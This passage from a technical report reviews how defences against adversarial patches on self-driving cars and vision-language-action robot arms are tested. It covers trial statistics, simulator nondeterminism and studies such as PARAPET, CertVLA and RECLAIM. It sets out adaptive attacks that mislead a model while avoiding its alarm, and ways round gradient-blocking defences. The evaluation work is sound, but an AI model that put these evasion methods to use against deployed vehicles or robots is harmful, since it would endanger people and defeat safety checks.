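| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A defence that passes each of the 45 stop-sign scenarios once could therefore still fail in about 6% of approaches. Only nine scenarios cover each speed, so a defence that passes all nine could still fail in 28% of approaches at that speed.

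The example specification requires a violation rate below 1% at every speed from 10 to 35 mph. To show this at 95% confidence, the developer needs 299 violation-free runs at each speed, or 1,794 runs for six speeds. At two minutes per run, this takes one computer about 60 hours. If the test plan allows one violation at a speed, that speed needs 473 runs.

When some runs fail, the tester can calculate a Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible true rates. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ runs, its endpoints are

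$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the results for ten trials. Five successes give a range of 24% to 76%, and three give 11% to 60%. These are the counts for the altered and unaltered flower shirts in the tests of Simlingo. For the nine roads out of 12 in the test of false data, the range is 47% to 91%.

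About 100 runs reduce the uncertainty to ±10 percentage points, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Telling two similar defences apart takes more runs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each system.

### Comparing the same scenarios in pairs

Running both versions of the car through the same scenarios can reduce this number. Suppose the undefended car fails in 30 of 100 scenarios and the defended car in 20. If the two sets of scenarios were unrelated, a difference this large would be fairly likely by chance (p ≈ 0.10). With matched scenarios, the tester can count how often the outcome changed:

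| | Defended car fails | Defended car succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended car fails** | 18 | 12 |
| **Undefended car succeeds** | 2 | 68 |

McNemar's test uses only the 14 scenarios where the outcomes differed, because the other 86 don't show which version is better. If the defence made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then have a probability of only 1.3%, so the defence probably helps.

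The totals would be the same if the defence had prevented all 30 failures but 20 new ones had appeared. The result would be very different, though, because the split would be 30 to 20 (p ≈ 0.20). In either case, the new failures are worth examining one by one, because the defence may have caused them, for example by masking the real sign.

Pairing is also useful for checking that a defence does not harm clean performance. No test can prove that the harm is exactly zero, so the specification should state how much is acceptable. In *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), even identical outcomes in 3,000 paired scenarios would only show that a candidate's success rate is at most 0.23 percentage points below the reference, after correcting for testing 25 candidates.

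Comparing many defences requires a stricter significance threshold, because some useless ones will look good by luck. If a developer tests 11 defences that do nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one appears to help is 43%. Dividing the threshold by 11 keeps that chance to at most 5%. The developer can also make the final decision on fresh scenarios, as *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* does.

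A similar error occurs when a tester checks the result after every run and stops as soon as the difference looks significant. Sequential tests avoid this with stricter thresholds that account for the repeated checks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test for comparing two robot controllers, and *Physical AI* reports that such a test reduced the number of trials by up to 32%.

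*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, which can save far more trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. For the stop-sign car, the score could be the distance between the car and the line when it stops. But a defence could improve the average by making the car stop earlier in easy scenarios, without preventing any violations. A graded score is therefore better for shortlisting defences than as the final pass criterion.

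### The same seed can give a different run

The simulator doesn't always repeat the same traffic when given the same random seed, though it is supposed to. The notes for CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018) describe two runs on the same machine with the same seeds. The images were almost identical until one pedestrian walked into another, which made the car wait and changed everything that followed.

Later work found the same problem in newer versions. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured significant differences between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions and identified collisions and a heavily loaded computer as major causes. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even with a fixed seed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems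 with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which tests a simulated rover, lists rounding errors, message delays and variations in how long the neural network takes to run as further causes.

The attack may also vary randomly between runs. Sahu and colleagues suggest that their electromagnetic attack gave erratic results because its coloured strips covered important parts of the image in only some runs. A tester should fix the random seeds for both the attack and the simulator, script the pedestrians where possible, and repeat each scenario several times.

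However, repeats add less information than new scenarios. Ten repeats of 45 scenarios make 450 runs, and without a violation these would seem to limit the failure rate to 0.7%. But if the car stops once in a given scenario, it will probably stop there again. With $m$ repeats and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of independent runs is effectively

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 450 runs provide as much information as about 82 independent runs, and the limit rises to 3.6%. If the simulator produces identical results each time a run is repeated, the extra runs add no information.

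### Three driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard

Wong and colleagues show how useful controls can be, although they tested attacks rather than a purpose-built defence. They took three driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public driving competition, and left the code, weights and settings unchanged. All three use cameras but no LiDAR. TCP and NEAT also use GPS route points, and TCP and Rails get simple route instructions such as "turn right". NEAT predicts waypoints, Rails predicts steering, throttle and braking directly, and TCP predicts both.

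The tests took place at two locations in one simulated town, a straight road and a right turn. All three programs drove through both without an infraction when there was no patch. The stopping attack was meant to halt the car on the straight road and used one patch of 4 m². The steering attack used two patches of 6 m², either to send the car into the opposing lane or to make it miss the turn.

To design the patches, the researchers recorded five drives along the road and eight through the turn, then ran 500 rounds of Auto-PGD on the images. They assumed the attacker has the vision model's weights but doesn't know the rest of the program. They switched off CARLA's lighting effects on the patch, so it looked more like an evenly lit screen than a printed sheet.

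| Program | Stopping attack | Steering attack | Steering attack with the GPS rule switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stops | Car stays in its lane | Car leaves its lane |
| NEAT | Car stops | Car stays in its lane | Car stays in its lane |
| Rails | Car stops | Not tested | Not tested |

For TCP, the researchers compared the stopping patch with no patch, a patch of random noise, and a patch optimised without correcting for colour and lighting. The car stopped only for the corrected patch. This shows that the optimised pattern caused the stop, rather than the presence of a large object on the road. Three repeats gave the same result, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The study also tested stopping at only one location.

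The steering patches also misled the vision models. On the straight road, TCP's waypoints pointed left, towards the opposing lane, but the car did not follow them. TCP and NEAT both have a rule that checks the waypoints against the GPS route. When the researchers switched off TCP's rule, the same patches caused a lane infraction. They calculate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the town's locations.

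NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rule, and Wong and colleagues think its PID controller was probably responsible. But another of their experiments suggests that the controller offers limited protection. When they switched off the rule and replaced the model's prediction with a constant false steering angle, the controller followed that angle and the car left its lane. The patch may have produced an error too small or too brief to push the car out of its lane.

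The GPS rule probably didn't prevent the stopping attack because it corrects only the direction of travel, which has no effect on a car that stands still. Rails does not use GPS route points, so a steering attack might well have succeeded against it. Unfortunately, the study didn't include one.

Anyone testing a new defence can use the same method of switching off parts one at a time. If a developer added a patch detector to TCP and tested it against these steering patches, the car would stay in its lane with or without the detector. To show that the detector helps, the developer would need it to keep the car in its lane with the GPS rule switched off.

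### Why old patches are not enough

The GPS rule has been tested only against an attacker who didn't know about it. Someone who knew how large a deviation it tolerates could try to steer the car off course by slightly less, or interfere with the GPS signal. Many tests of purpose-built defences have the same gap. They use old patches that were optimised to mislead the detector before the defence existed, so nothing in the patches' design helps them get past the defence.

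*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. If the developer then changes the defence, it has to be tested again with a new attack. The paper also recommends scoring the defence on each input against the attack that works best on that input. Suppose one patch succeeds only in scenarios 1 to 10 out of 100, and another only in scenarios 11 to 20. Each succeeds 10% of the time, but an attacker who can choose the patch for each scenario succeeds 20% of the time.

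For a defence that raises an alarm, the attacker has two aims: to mislead the model and to avoid the alarm. The optimisation from the start of this report gains a second term:

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L_{\text{model}}(t(p)) + \lambda \, L_{\text{alarm}}(t(p))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch and $t$ is a viewing condition. $L_{\text{model}}$ is small when the detector misses the sign, $L_{\text{alarm}}$ is small when there is no alarm, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the old attack. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that misses and alarms are independent:

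| $\lambda$ | Sign missed | Alarm raised | Sign missed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 56% |
| 10 | 15% | 2% | 14.7% |

A tester who tried only the first or last row would conclude that the defence works well. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) therefore tunes a similar constant by repeatedly halving the search range, and settles on 100. An attacker who wants to trigger the fallback and stop the car would reward alarms instead. Against a defence that cleans or masks the image, the attacker needs no alarm term but has to pass the patch through the defence during optimisation.

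Few developers of driving defences had run such tests by 2022. Shen and colleagues found some form of adaptive attack in only three of the eight defence papers they surveyed. In one, the researchers applied existing attacks to their own defence model. In another, they attacked the camera and LiDAR at the same time to defeat a defence that compares the two sensors. In the third, they designed attacks around the LiDAR shadows that their defences relied on. In all three cases, the researchers reported that their defences held.

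Results from developers' own adaptive attacks deserve some scepticism. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single method worked against all 13, and they conclude that these tests cannot be automated because each attack has to be tailored to the defence. Developers also have little incentive to spend months defeating their own work, so it helps to give the task to another team.

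Later work has not consistently included adaptive attacks. Sahu and colleagues did not test AD² against one. They argue that such an attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise would disturb. This may be true, but they offer no measurements to support it.

Zheng and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on patch defences, using still images, and explained why the results differed between defences. LGS detects abrupt changes between pixels, so an attacker can defeat it by making the patch smoother. Jedi detects unusually high information content, and Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the network. These two defences held up better because removing either property also makes the patch less effective.

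PAD and DIFFender, a defence based on a diffusion model, also held up fairly well, but this was because PAD's large segmentation model and DIFFender's randomness made it hard for an attacker to calculate useful gradients. A better attack method might overcome that difficulty. Jedi and Zmask seem to have a sounder basis, although both performed worse than PAD against ordinary patches.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) lets attack and defence programs revise themselves in turn, on a driving platform and a humanoid robot. In the driving tests, the attackers began to target the new defence after a few rounds. One attacked the backup driver's LiDAR data, and another deliberately triggered the defence's stand-down, which ended in a collision. Some of these attacks are commands sent inside the software rather than physical perturbations, and each attacker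 had only one run per round. Still, the results are a good reason to include the fallback among the attacker's targets.

### When there is no usable gradient

Many defences contain a step that blocks the gradient. Bit-depth reduction is a simple case. If it rounds pixel values down to multiples of 32, every value from 96 to 127 becomes 96. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the optimiser cannot tell which way to change the patch. The defence may look robust although a slightly larger change would defeat it. A tester has several ways around this:

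- **Use a stand-in for the blocked step.** The image goes through the real defence, but the gradient calculation treats the defence as if it had left the image unchanged. This is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* uses it against JPEG compression and LGS, whose output looks much like their input.
- **Replace a complicated decision with a random one.** The defence in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* moves the camera to collect more views of a suspicious scene. Instead of calculating gradients through the program that chooses the views, the attack draws views at random from the whole permitted range and optimises the patch for all of them.
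- **Attack the parts separately.** The same study attacks the perception model and the movement program individually as well as together, because an attack on the whole chain isn't always the strongest.
- **Attack a similar model.** The tester optimises the patch on a model with usable gradients and then tries it on the protected system.
- **Search by trial and error.** The tester changes the patch, runs the simulation and keeps whatever works better. This needs no gradient at all.

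Trial and error becomes slow when there are many values to change. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values. Measuring the effect of each one separately takes 769 runs, or about 26 hours at two minutes per run, and completes only one step of the optimisation. The search becomes practical if the tester varies only a few properties, such as the patch's size, position and strength.

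Before taking a failed attack as evidence that a defence works, the tester should also try an unreasonably strong version, such as a patch that covers the whole sign. If that fails too, the attack probably contains an error.

### PARAPET's search for the most damaging sign

In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) describe PARAPET, a tool they built around this kind of search. They argue that a fixed set of tests cannot measure robustness, because an attacker will look for conditions the tests don't cover. PARAPET instead estimates how hard it is for an attacker to find a disturbance that defeats a particular defence.

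In one example, the attacker replaces a stop sign with one carrying a ShapeShifter pattern. The search can vary five numbers: the strength of the pattern, the height of the sign, and its rotation about three axes. The defence compares the outputs of two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with the car's GPS position and a map of known stop signs. The researchers used 45 simulated drives without an attack to learn how well the detectors normally agree. When the readings fit an attack better than normal driving, the defence alerts the driver and switches off automated driving.

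PARAPET gives every disturbance a score, with lower scores meaning greater success for the attacker. The attacker's greatest success is a missed sign with no alert, followed by an alert that comes too late for safe braking, and then an unnecessary alert. The score also accounts for how noticeable the altered sign is. Because the simulation can vary from run to run, PARAPET estimates the probability of a failure instead of relying on a single outcome.

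Each simulation took about an hour. Trying ten values for each of the five numbers would require 100,000 simulations, or more than 11 years, so the researchers used Bayesian optimisation:

1. They simulated 100 different approaches to a sign to get a first set of scores.
2. A statistical model used these scores to predict the score of any other setting, together with the uncertainty of that prediction.
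3. A formula picked the most promising setting to try next.
4. They simulated it, added the result to the model and returned to step 3.

The formula in step 3 was expected improvement, which calculates how far a new setting is likely to beat the lowest score so far:

$$\text{EI}(x) = (f_{\text{best}} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$f_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest score so far, $\mu$ is the predicted score and $\sigma$ is its uncertainty. $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

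Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.50. One setting, close to others already tested, has a predicted score of 0.52 with an uncertainty of 0.02. Another, in an unexplored region, has a predicted score of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.15. The expected improvement is 0.0017 for the first and 0.0227 for the second. The search therefore tests the unexplored setting next, even though its predicted score is worse, because it has a much better chance of a large improvement.

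After 150 such steps, the search had found no disturbance that defeated the defence. Molina-Markham and colleagues report a total computing time of over ten days, which is consistent with 250 one-hour simulations. They also printed three of the signs and tested them with a real vehicle.

For comparison, they scored a trivial defence that never raises an alert. It did worse than the real defence on disturbances that the real defence detected, but about the same on some others. A fixed test containing only those other disturbances would have shown little difference between a working defence and none. Scoring a second trivial defence that always raises an alert would also have shown how heavily the score penalises unnecessary alerts.

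### What a failed search proves

The search adapted the sign's position and the pattern's strength to the defence, but the pattern was always ShapeShifter, which targets Faster R-CNN. The defence relies partly on disagreement between Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. An attacker who knew this would design a pattern that misleads both detectors, especially since they share a camera. Such an attack might fail because the map would still indicate a stop sign, but the search did not test it.

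A search can also miss a weakness inside the ranges it covers. Suppose the attack works only within one fifth of the range of each of the five numbers. This region makes up $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, of all possible settings, so 250 random tries would miss it 92% of the time. Bayesian optimisation should do better if the scores fall gradually towards the region, but not if they drop suddenly at its edge.

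The number of attempts also depends on what counts as an attempt. In 250 hours, a computer that processes 20 images a second could test 18 million images on the detectors alone. An attacker could do this first and use the slow driving simulation only for the best candidates.

A claim that a defence is "robust" should therefore state the attacker's search budget. The table gives the main entries for the two driving studies:

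| | Wong and colleagues | Molina-Markham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack varied | Colours of one or two patches | Strength of the pattern, height and three angles of the sign |
| Knowledge used | Weights of the vision model, but not the rules or controller | Weights of one detector, and scores from the defended car |
| Feedback | The model's output on recorded images | Simulated approaches |
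| Search | 500 rounds of Auto-PGD | 100 starting simulations and 150 further steps |

In the second case, a developer could write, "We found no failure in about 250 simulated hours of searching over five properties of a ShapeShifter sign." This is less impressive than a claim of robustness, but another team can check it and try a larger search.

Different defences need different adaptive attacks, so a comparison can be fair only if both attackers get the same budget. A developer who spends a month attacking a rival's defence and an afternoon attacking their own will almost certainly conclude that their own is better. Reporting the attacker's best result after, say, 50, 100 and 250 simulations also helps, because a result that is still improving at the end shows that the search stopped too early.

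## Robot arms and drones controlled by vision-language models

In the driving tests, a tracker, a map or a GPS rule often kept the car on course after the vision model made an error. A robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA) often has no such protection between the model and the motors, so misleading the model may be enough to make the arm fail its task.

### From an image and an instruction to a movement

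Most of the studies in this section attack OpenVLA, a public model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 970,000 robot demonstrations, according to *OpenVLA* (2024). Suppose someone tells the robot to put an aubergine into a pot. The model then repeats these steps until the task ends:

1. A visual encoder divides the camera image into 256 squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
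2. A small network, the projector, converts the embeddings into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives the image embeddings together with the instruction and predicts seven action tokens.
4. The software converts the tokens into a small change in the hand's position and orientation and a command for the gripper.
5. The arm moves, and the camera takes a new image.

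Each token stands for one of 256 equal intervals within the range of movements in the training data (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). If that range were 2 centimetres in either direction, each interval would be about 0.16 millimetres wide.

Other VLAs produce continuous movements instead of tokens. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes models that use diffusion or flow matching, which turn random numbers into a movement in several steps. The models π0 and π0.5 work this way. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), calculates continuous movements with a small added network. Many of these models plan several movements at a time, in a group called an action chunk.

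### Why one patch can disturb a whole task

OpenVLA receives only the current image, so it has no record of where the pot was a moment ago. A camera above a table may also have the same patch in view for the whole task, whereas a car passes a sign within seconds. The patch can affect the robot's actions without touching the pot, because the language model combines information from all 256 squares of the image.

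The errors also accumulate. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, compared the direction of the arm's movement with and without a patch. In the first step after the patch appeared, most directions differed by 30 to 60 degrees. If the hand should move forward by 1 centimetre per step but moves at 45 degrees to that direction, it is about 7 centimetres too far to the side after ten steps. The next images show a situation that may be rare in the training data. Short tasks with little room for movement were harder to disrupt, because the arm could correct small errors before the end.

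The training data may contribute to the weakness. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, noticed that their optimised patches looked a little like robot arms. They suspect that the encoder relies too heavily on the arm's appearance, because an arm fills much of almost every training image. Their attack raised the failure rate by 75 percentage points for OpenVLA, 62 for OpenVLA-OFT and 31 for π0. The last two also use a camera on the wrist, and π0 was trained on wrist images from the beginning. Their smaller increases fit the explanation, but the three models differ in many other ways.

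### What LIBERO measures

These studies use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes the four groups of ten tasks used in the robot tests. The last column gives the success rate that Xu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA without an attack.

| Group | What changes between tasks | Step limit | Success without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
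| Spatial | The arrangement of the objects | 220 | 85.9% |
| Object | The object to pick up | 280 | 88.0% |
| Goal | The goal, with the same objects | 300 | 73.1% |
| Long | Each task needs several actions in sequence | 520 | 51.9% |

A run succeeds if the arm completes its task, such as putting a tin of soup into a basket, within the step limit. LIBERO is a closed-loop test like the driving simulations, but its results have to be interpreted differently.

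An arm that stops fails its task, even though stopping may be safe for a car. LIBERO's success rate does not measure danger, because it counts a motionless arm and an arm that sweeps a glass off the table as the same failure. No one reaches across the simulated table. The simulation also pauses while the model calculates, so a slow defence does not lower the success rate. OpenVLA fails about a quarter of the tasks even without an attack.

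Testers often paste the patch into the camera image at fixed pixels instead of placing it in the simulated room. The arm then never passes in front of the patch, and the patch may cover the object the arm needs. Even a patch not designed as an attack can therefore lower the success rate. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, random noise lowered OpenVLA's average success from 75% to 53%. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that an unoptimised, ordinary-looking picture lowered it from 76.5% to 60.5%.

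By contrast, *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect from a grey square or a patch with shuffled pixels. It placed patches only on the background, so much of the damage in the other two studies may have come from patches hiding objects.

### A printed patch and a real arm

Wang, Han and colleagues also tested a printed patch on hardware. They used OpenVLA to control an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper and an overhead camera. The patch measured 18 by 18 centimetres and stood on a rigid support in the workspace, facing the camera.

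| Task | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

With 50 trials per condition, chance cannot plausibly explain these differences. For the bottle, the Wilson intervals are 58% to 83% without the patch and 6% to 24% with it. But the comparison did not include a harmless board of the same size. If such a board lowered success with the bottle by 22 percentage points, as random noise did in simulation, success would fall to 50%, and the optimised pattern would account for the remaining 38 points of the drop.

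The attacker in this study knows less than attackers in many earlier studies. They can query the model and use its internal attention, a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of the image. But they see only the start of the task (30 steps in the main comparison) and have to design one fixed patch for the rest. In LIBERO, the patches made 81.0% of runs fail.

Wang, Han and colleagues then tried two simple defences in simulation. JPEG compression lowered the failure rate to 79.2% and Gaussian blurring to 80.2%, so neither stopped the attack. The larger shapes and colours in a patch probably survive both. A stronger blur would remove more of the pattern, but would also make the edge of a bowl harder for the arm to find.

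### Training the encoder to resist patches

Xu and colleagues retrained only OpenVLA's visual encoder. Their goal was for an image with a patch to produce nearly the same embeddings as the same image without it. The language model can then stay unchanged. If $E_0$ is the original encoder and $E$ the new one, the training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(v_\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

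averaged over many images. Here $v$ is a clean image and $v_\delta$ is the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean images, and the second pulls the attacked embeddings back towards the clean ones.

The training patches come from the researchers' own attack, EDPA, which changes the embeddings as much as possible and disrupts their match with the instruction. The software keeps optimising the patch and resets it to random colours every 1,000 rounds, so the encoder learns from many patches, including unfinished ones.

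The table shows average success across the four groups of tasks, with 1,500 runs per group and condition. UADA and UPA are older attacks that directly target the robot's movements and were not used in training.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

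The retrained encoder almost completely removed the effect of random noise and reduced clean performance very little. It helped much less against optimised patches, and the results varied widely by task type. The arm completed 60.6% of the Spatial tasks under EDPA but only 8.8% of the Long ones, where the remaining errors had more time to accumulate.

Like other adversarial training, the defence should add no delay. The main uncertainty is how well it would work against new patches. Xu and colleagues attacked the encoder repeatedly during training, but they don't make clear whether they optimised the EDPA patches again on the finished encoder for the final test. If they didn't, an attacker with a copy of that encoder could probably do better than these results suggest. They tested the defence only in simulation.

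### CertVLA's limit on the movement

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts PatchCleanser's masks to robot movements. PatchCleanser checks whether labels agree exactly, but a movement can change slightly with every mask, so CertVLA allows small differences.

To set it, the researchers run the robot without an attack and measure how much the movement changes when they add a second mask $j$ to a first mask $i$. The value that 95% of these changes stay below becomes $Q_{ij}$, the normal variation for that pair of masks. A separate set of clean runs then determines a common factor $\tau$. During a task, CertVLA works as follows:

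1. It covers the image with mask $i$ and calculates a movement $A_i$.
2. It adds every second mask $j$ in turn and calculates the movements $A_{ij}$.
3. It accepts $A_i$ if the difference $d$ stays within the tolerance for every second mask:

$$d(A_{ij}, A_i) \le \tau\, Q_{ij}$$

4. If one difference is too large, it tries the next first mask.
5. If no first mask passes, it still chooses a movement but marks it as uncertified.

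Suppose the tolerance is 3 millimetres for every pair, and a patch pushes the hand 10 millimetres to the left. If the first mask leaves the patch visible, one of the second masks covers it and changes the movement by 10 millimetres, so CertVLA rejects that first mask. If the first mask covers the patch, the second masks change the movement only slightly, so CertVLA accepts that first mask.

The proof works because, if the patch is within the size limit, at least one second mask covers it completely. An accepted movement is therefore always within the tolerance of a movement that the patch could not influence. This holds for any patch pattern, including one designed by an attacker who knows the defence.

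It does not guarantee that the task succeeds. In the example, a weaker patch that pushes the hand by 2 millimetres would pass. If 100 such errors all pointed the same way and the arm never corrected them, the hand would end up 20 centimetres off. The masks may also hide the object the robot needs. Lu and colleagues therefore prove task success only under the extra condition that movements this close to the masked predictions always complete the task.

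In LIBERO, they counted a run as certified only if the arm completed the task and every decision passed the check.

| Model | Success under patch attacks | Certified success | Success under texture attacks | Certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
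| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

In the texture attacks, the pattern covers the surface of an object instead of a flat patch. The results are high, but the main table has no undefended runs under the same attacks and no defended runs without an attack, so it is unclear how many failures CertVLA prevented or how much the masks harm performance when there is no attack.

The certified rates also need an explanation, because 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's attacked runs passed every check. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that at least half of new clean runs should pass, and this kind of calibration should not accept many more than half unless many runs have exactly the same score. The test runs may have differed from the calibration runs, so anyone repeating the study should also report how many clean runs pass.

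Speed is a serious obstacle for CertVLA. With 64 masks, one of the settings that Lu and colleagues examined, it needs 66 model runs even if the first mask passes, and 4,161 in the worst case. An OpenVLA run took 265 milliseconds in tests by Zhu, Guo and colleagues, so 66 runs in sequence would take about 17 seconds. Processing several images together would reduce the time, and a model that plans several movements at once makes fewer decisions.

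In a small hardware trial, a real arm with two cameras, controlled by π0.5, repeated a pick-and-place task ten times per condition. It succeeded nine times without the patch, four times with the patch alone and six times with the patch and CertVLA. CertVLA certified three of those six successes. The difference between four and six could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.66).

On a real arm, the patch may also exceed the size limit in the wrist camera's image as the hand approaches, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

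### RECLAIM's search for suspicious attention

RECLAIM removes the patch from the image without retraining the model or adding a second one. It uses the model's own attention to find the patch, since an effective patch often draws attention away from the arm and the objects:

1. RECLAIM looks for areas that keep attracting attention over time.
2. It uses the joint angles to calculate where the arm and gripper appear in the image. It discounts attention there, because a robot has good reason to attend to its own hand. Up to five of the remaining areas become suspects.
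3. It tries nine ways of editing each suspect area, such as grey paint, blurring or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the model on each edited image.
4. It keeps an edit as a candidate only if attention to the area falls and a different type of edit leaves a similar pattern of attention elsewhere.
5. It applies the candidate with the highest score, or leaves the image unchanged if none qualifies.
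6. It normally keeps the chosen edit until the next full search, 20 steps later. It drops the edit earlier if, for example, the arm moves into the edited area.

The score in step 5 is

$$J = \frac{m_0-m}{m_0}+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|}$$

where $m_0$ and $m$ are the shares of attention on the area before and after the edit. $\Delta H$ is the reduction in the model's uncertainty about its next movement, and $s$ is a typical value for that change. If an edit cuts attention from 30% to 6% and reduces uncertainty by exactly $s$, the score is $0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95$. The second term can never exceed 0.3, so attention usually decides the choice.

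Under the UADA attack, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate in LIBERO from 0% to 52.9% in 240 runs. PAD, the slow masking defence from the earlier comparison of object detectors, reached 40.8%. When Zhu, Guo and colleagues removed RECLAIM's memory, so that it repeated the search at every step and kept no earlier edits, the success rate fell to 4.2%.

The benefit was much smaller for another VLA, NORA. The same type of attack left NORA with a success rate of 37.1%, and RECLAIM raised it only to 40.1%. Attention may not reveal patches equally well in every model.

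RECLAIM barely changed the clean success rate overall (68.8% without it, 67.5% with it), but in the Long tasks the rate fell from 50% to 30%. Those two Long figures come from only 20 runs each. Success in the Long tasks also fell when the patches were harmless, by 25 percentage points with 60 runs each, so the loss is probably real. RECLAIM may sometimes erase something the arm needs later in the task.

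The average time per step rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. The increase came from a full search every 20 steps, which took 5.9 seconds, while the steps in between took no longer than usual. A real arm would have to stand still during each search, or continue with an old edit while the search runs in the background.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues used patches prepared in advance and reported no adaptive attack or hardware trial. An adaptive test should include patches that mislead the model while attracting little of its attention, and patches placed close to the arm, where RECLAIM discounts attention by design.

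### Comparing the three defences

The table uses OpenVLA's average success in LIBERO unless it says otherwise. An arrow separates the results without and with the defence.

| | Retrained encoder | CertVLA | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under UADA | 2.6% → 21.7% | 94.0% with the defence, for patch attacks in general | 0% → 52.9% |
| Success under EDPA | 0% → 34.2% | – | 3.3% → 53.8% |
| Success under UPA | 2.6% → 38.6% | – | 8.8% → 38.3% |
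| Success without an attack | 74.7% → 73.3% | Not in the main results | 68.8% → 67.5% |
| Speed | Should be unchanged | At least 66 model runs per decision with 64 masks | 265 → 549 ms per step, with pauses of 5.9 s |
| Attacker who knows the defence | Patches adapted during training; unclear for the final test | Proof for patches within the size limit | Not tested |
| Hardware | None | 10 trials per condition with π0.5: 40% → 60% | None |

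CertVLA's 94% is not comparable with the other results because its OpenVLA model had extra training on masked images, and did better under attack than the ordinary model did with no attack. Patch size also affects the comparison. Xu and colleagues used patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, as did Zhu, Guo and colleagues. Lu and colleagues fixed the certified size at 38 by 38 pixels in one experiment, and a guarantee for that size would not cover the 50-by-50 patches.

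The other two columns are closer, but RECLAIM's patches were always on the background, while those in the encoder study could hide objects. No encoder can recover an object that isn't in the image. RECLAIM's lead under UADA may therefore be partly due to an easier test.

Attacks with the same name can differ in strength between studies. UADA caused 97% of runs to fail in the encoder study but 59% in the tests by Wang, Han and colleagues, who let it use only the first 30 steps of each task.

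For a robot that has to react quickly, the retrained encoder is the most practical of the three, although it still fails most attacked tasks. RECLAIM's pauses could be acceptable for a slow arm that works away from people. CertVLA is the best choice where a proof matters more than speed, but it would have to be changed to stop the arm when a movement is uncertified, because in the published version the arm keeps moving.

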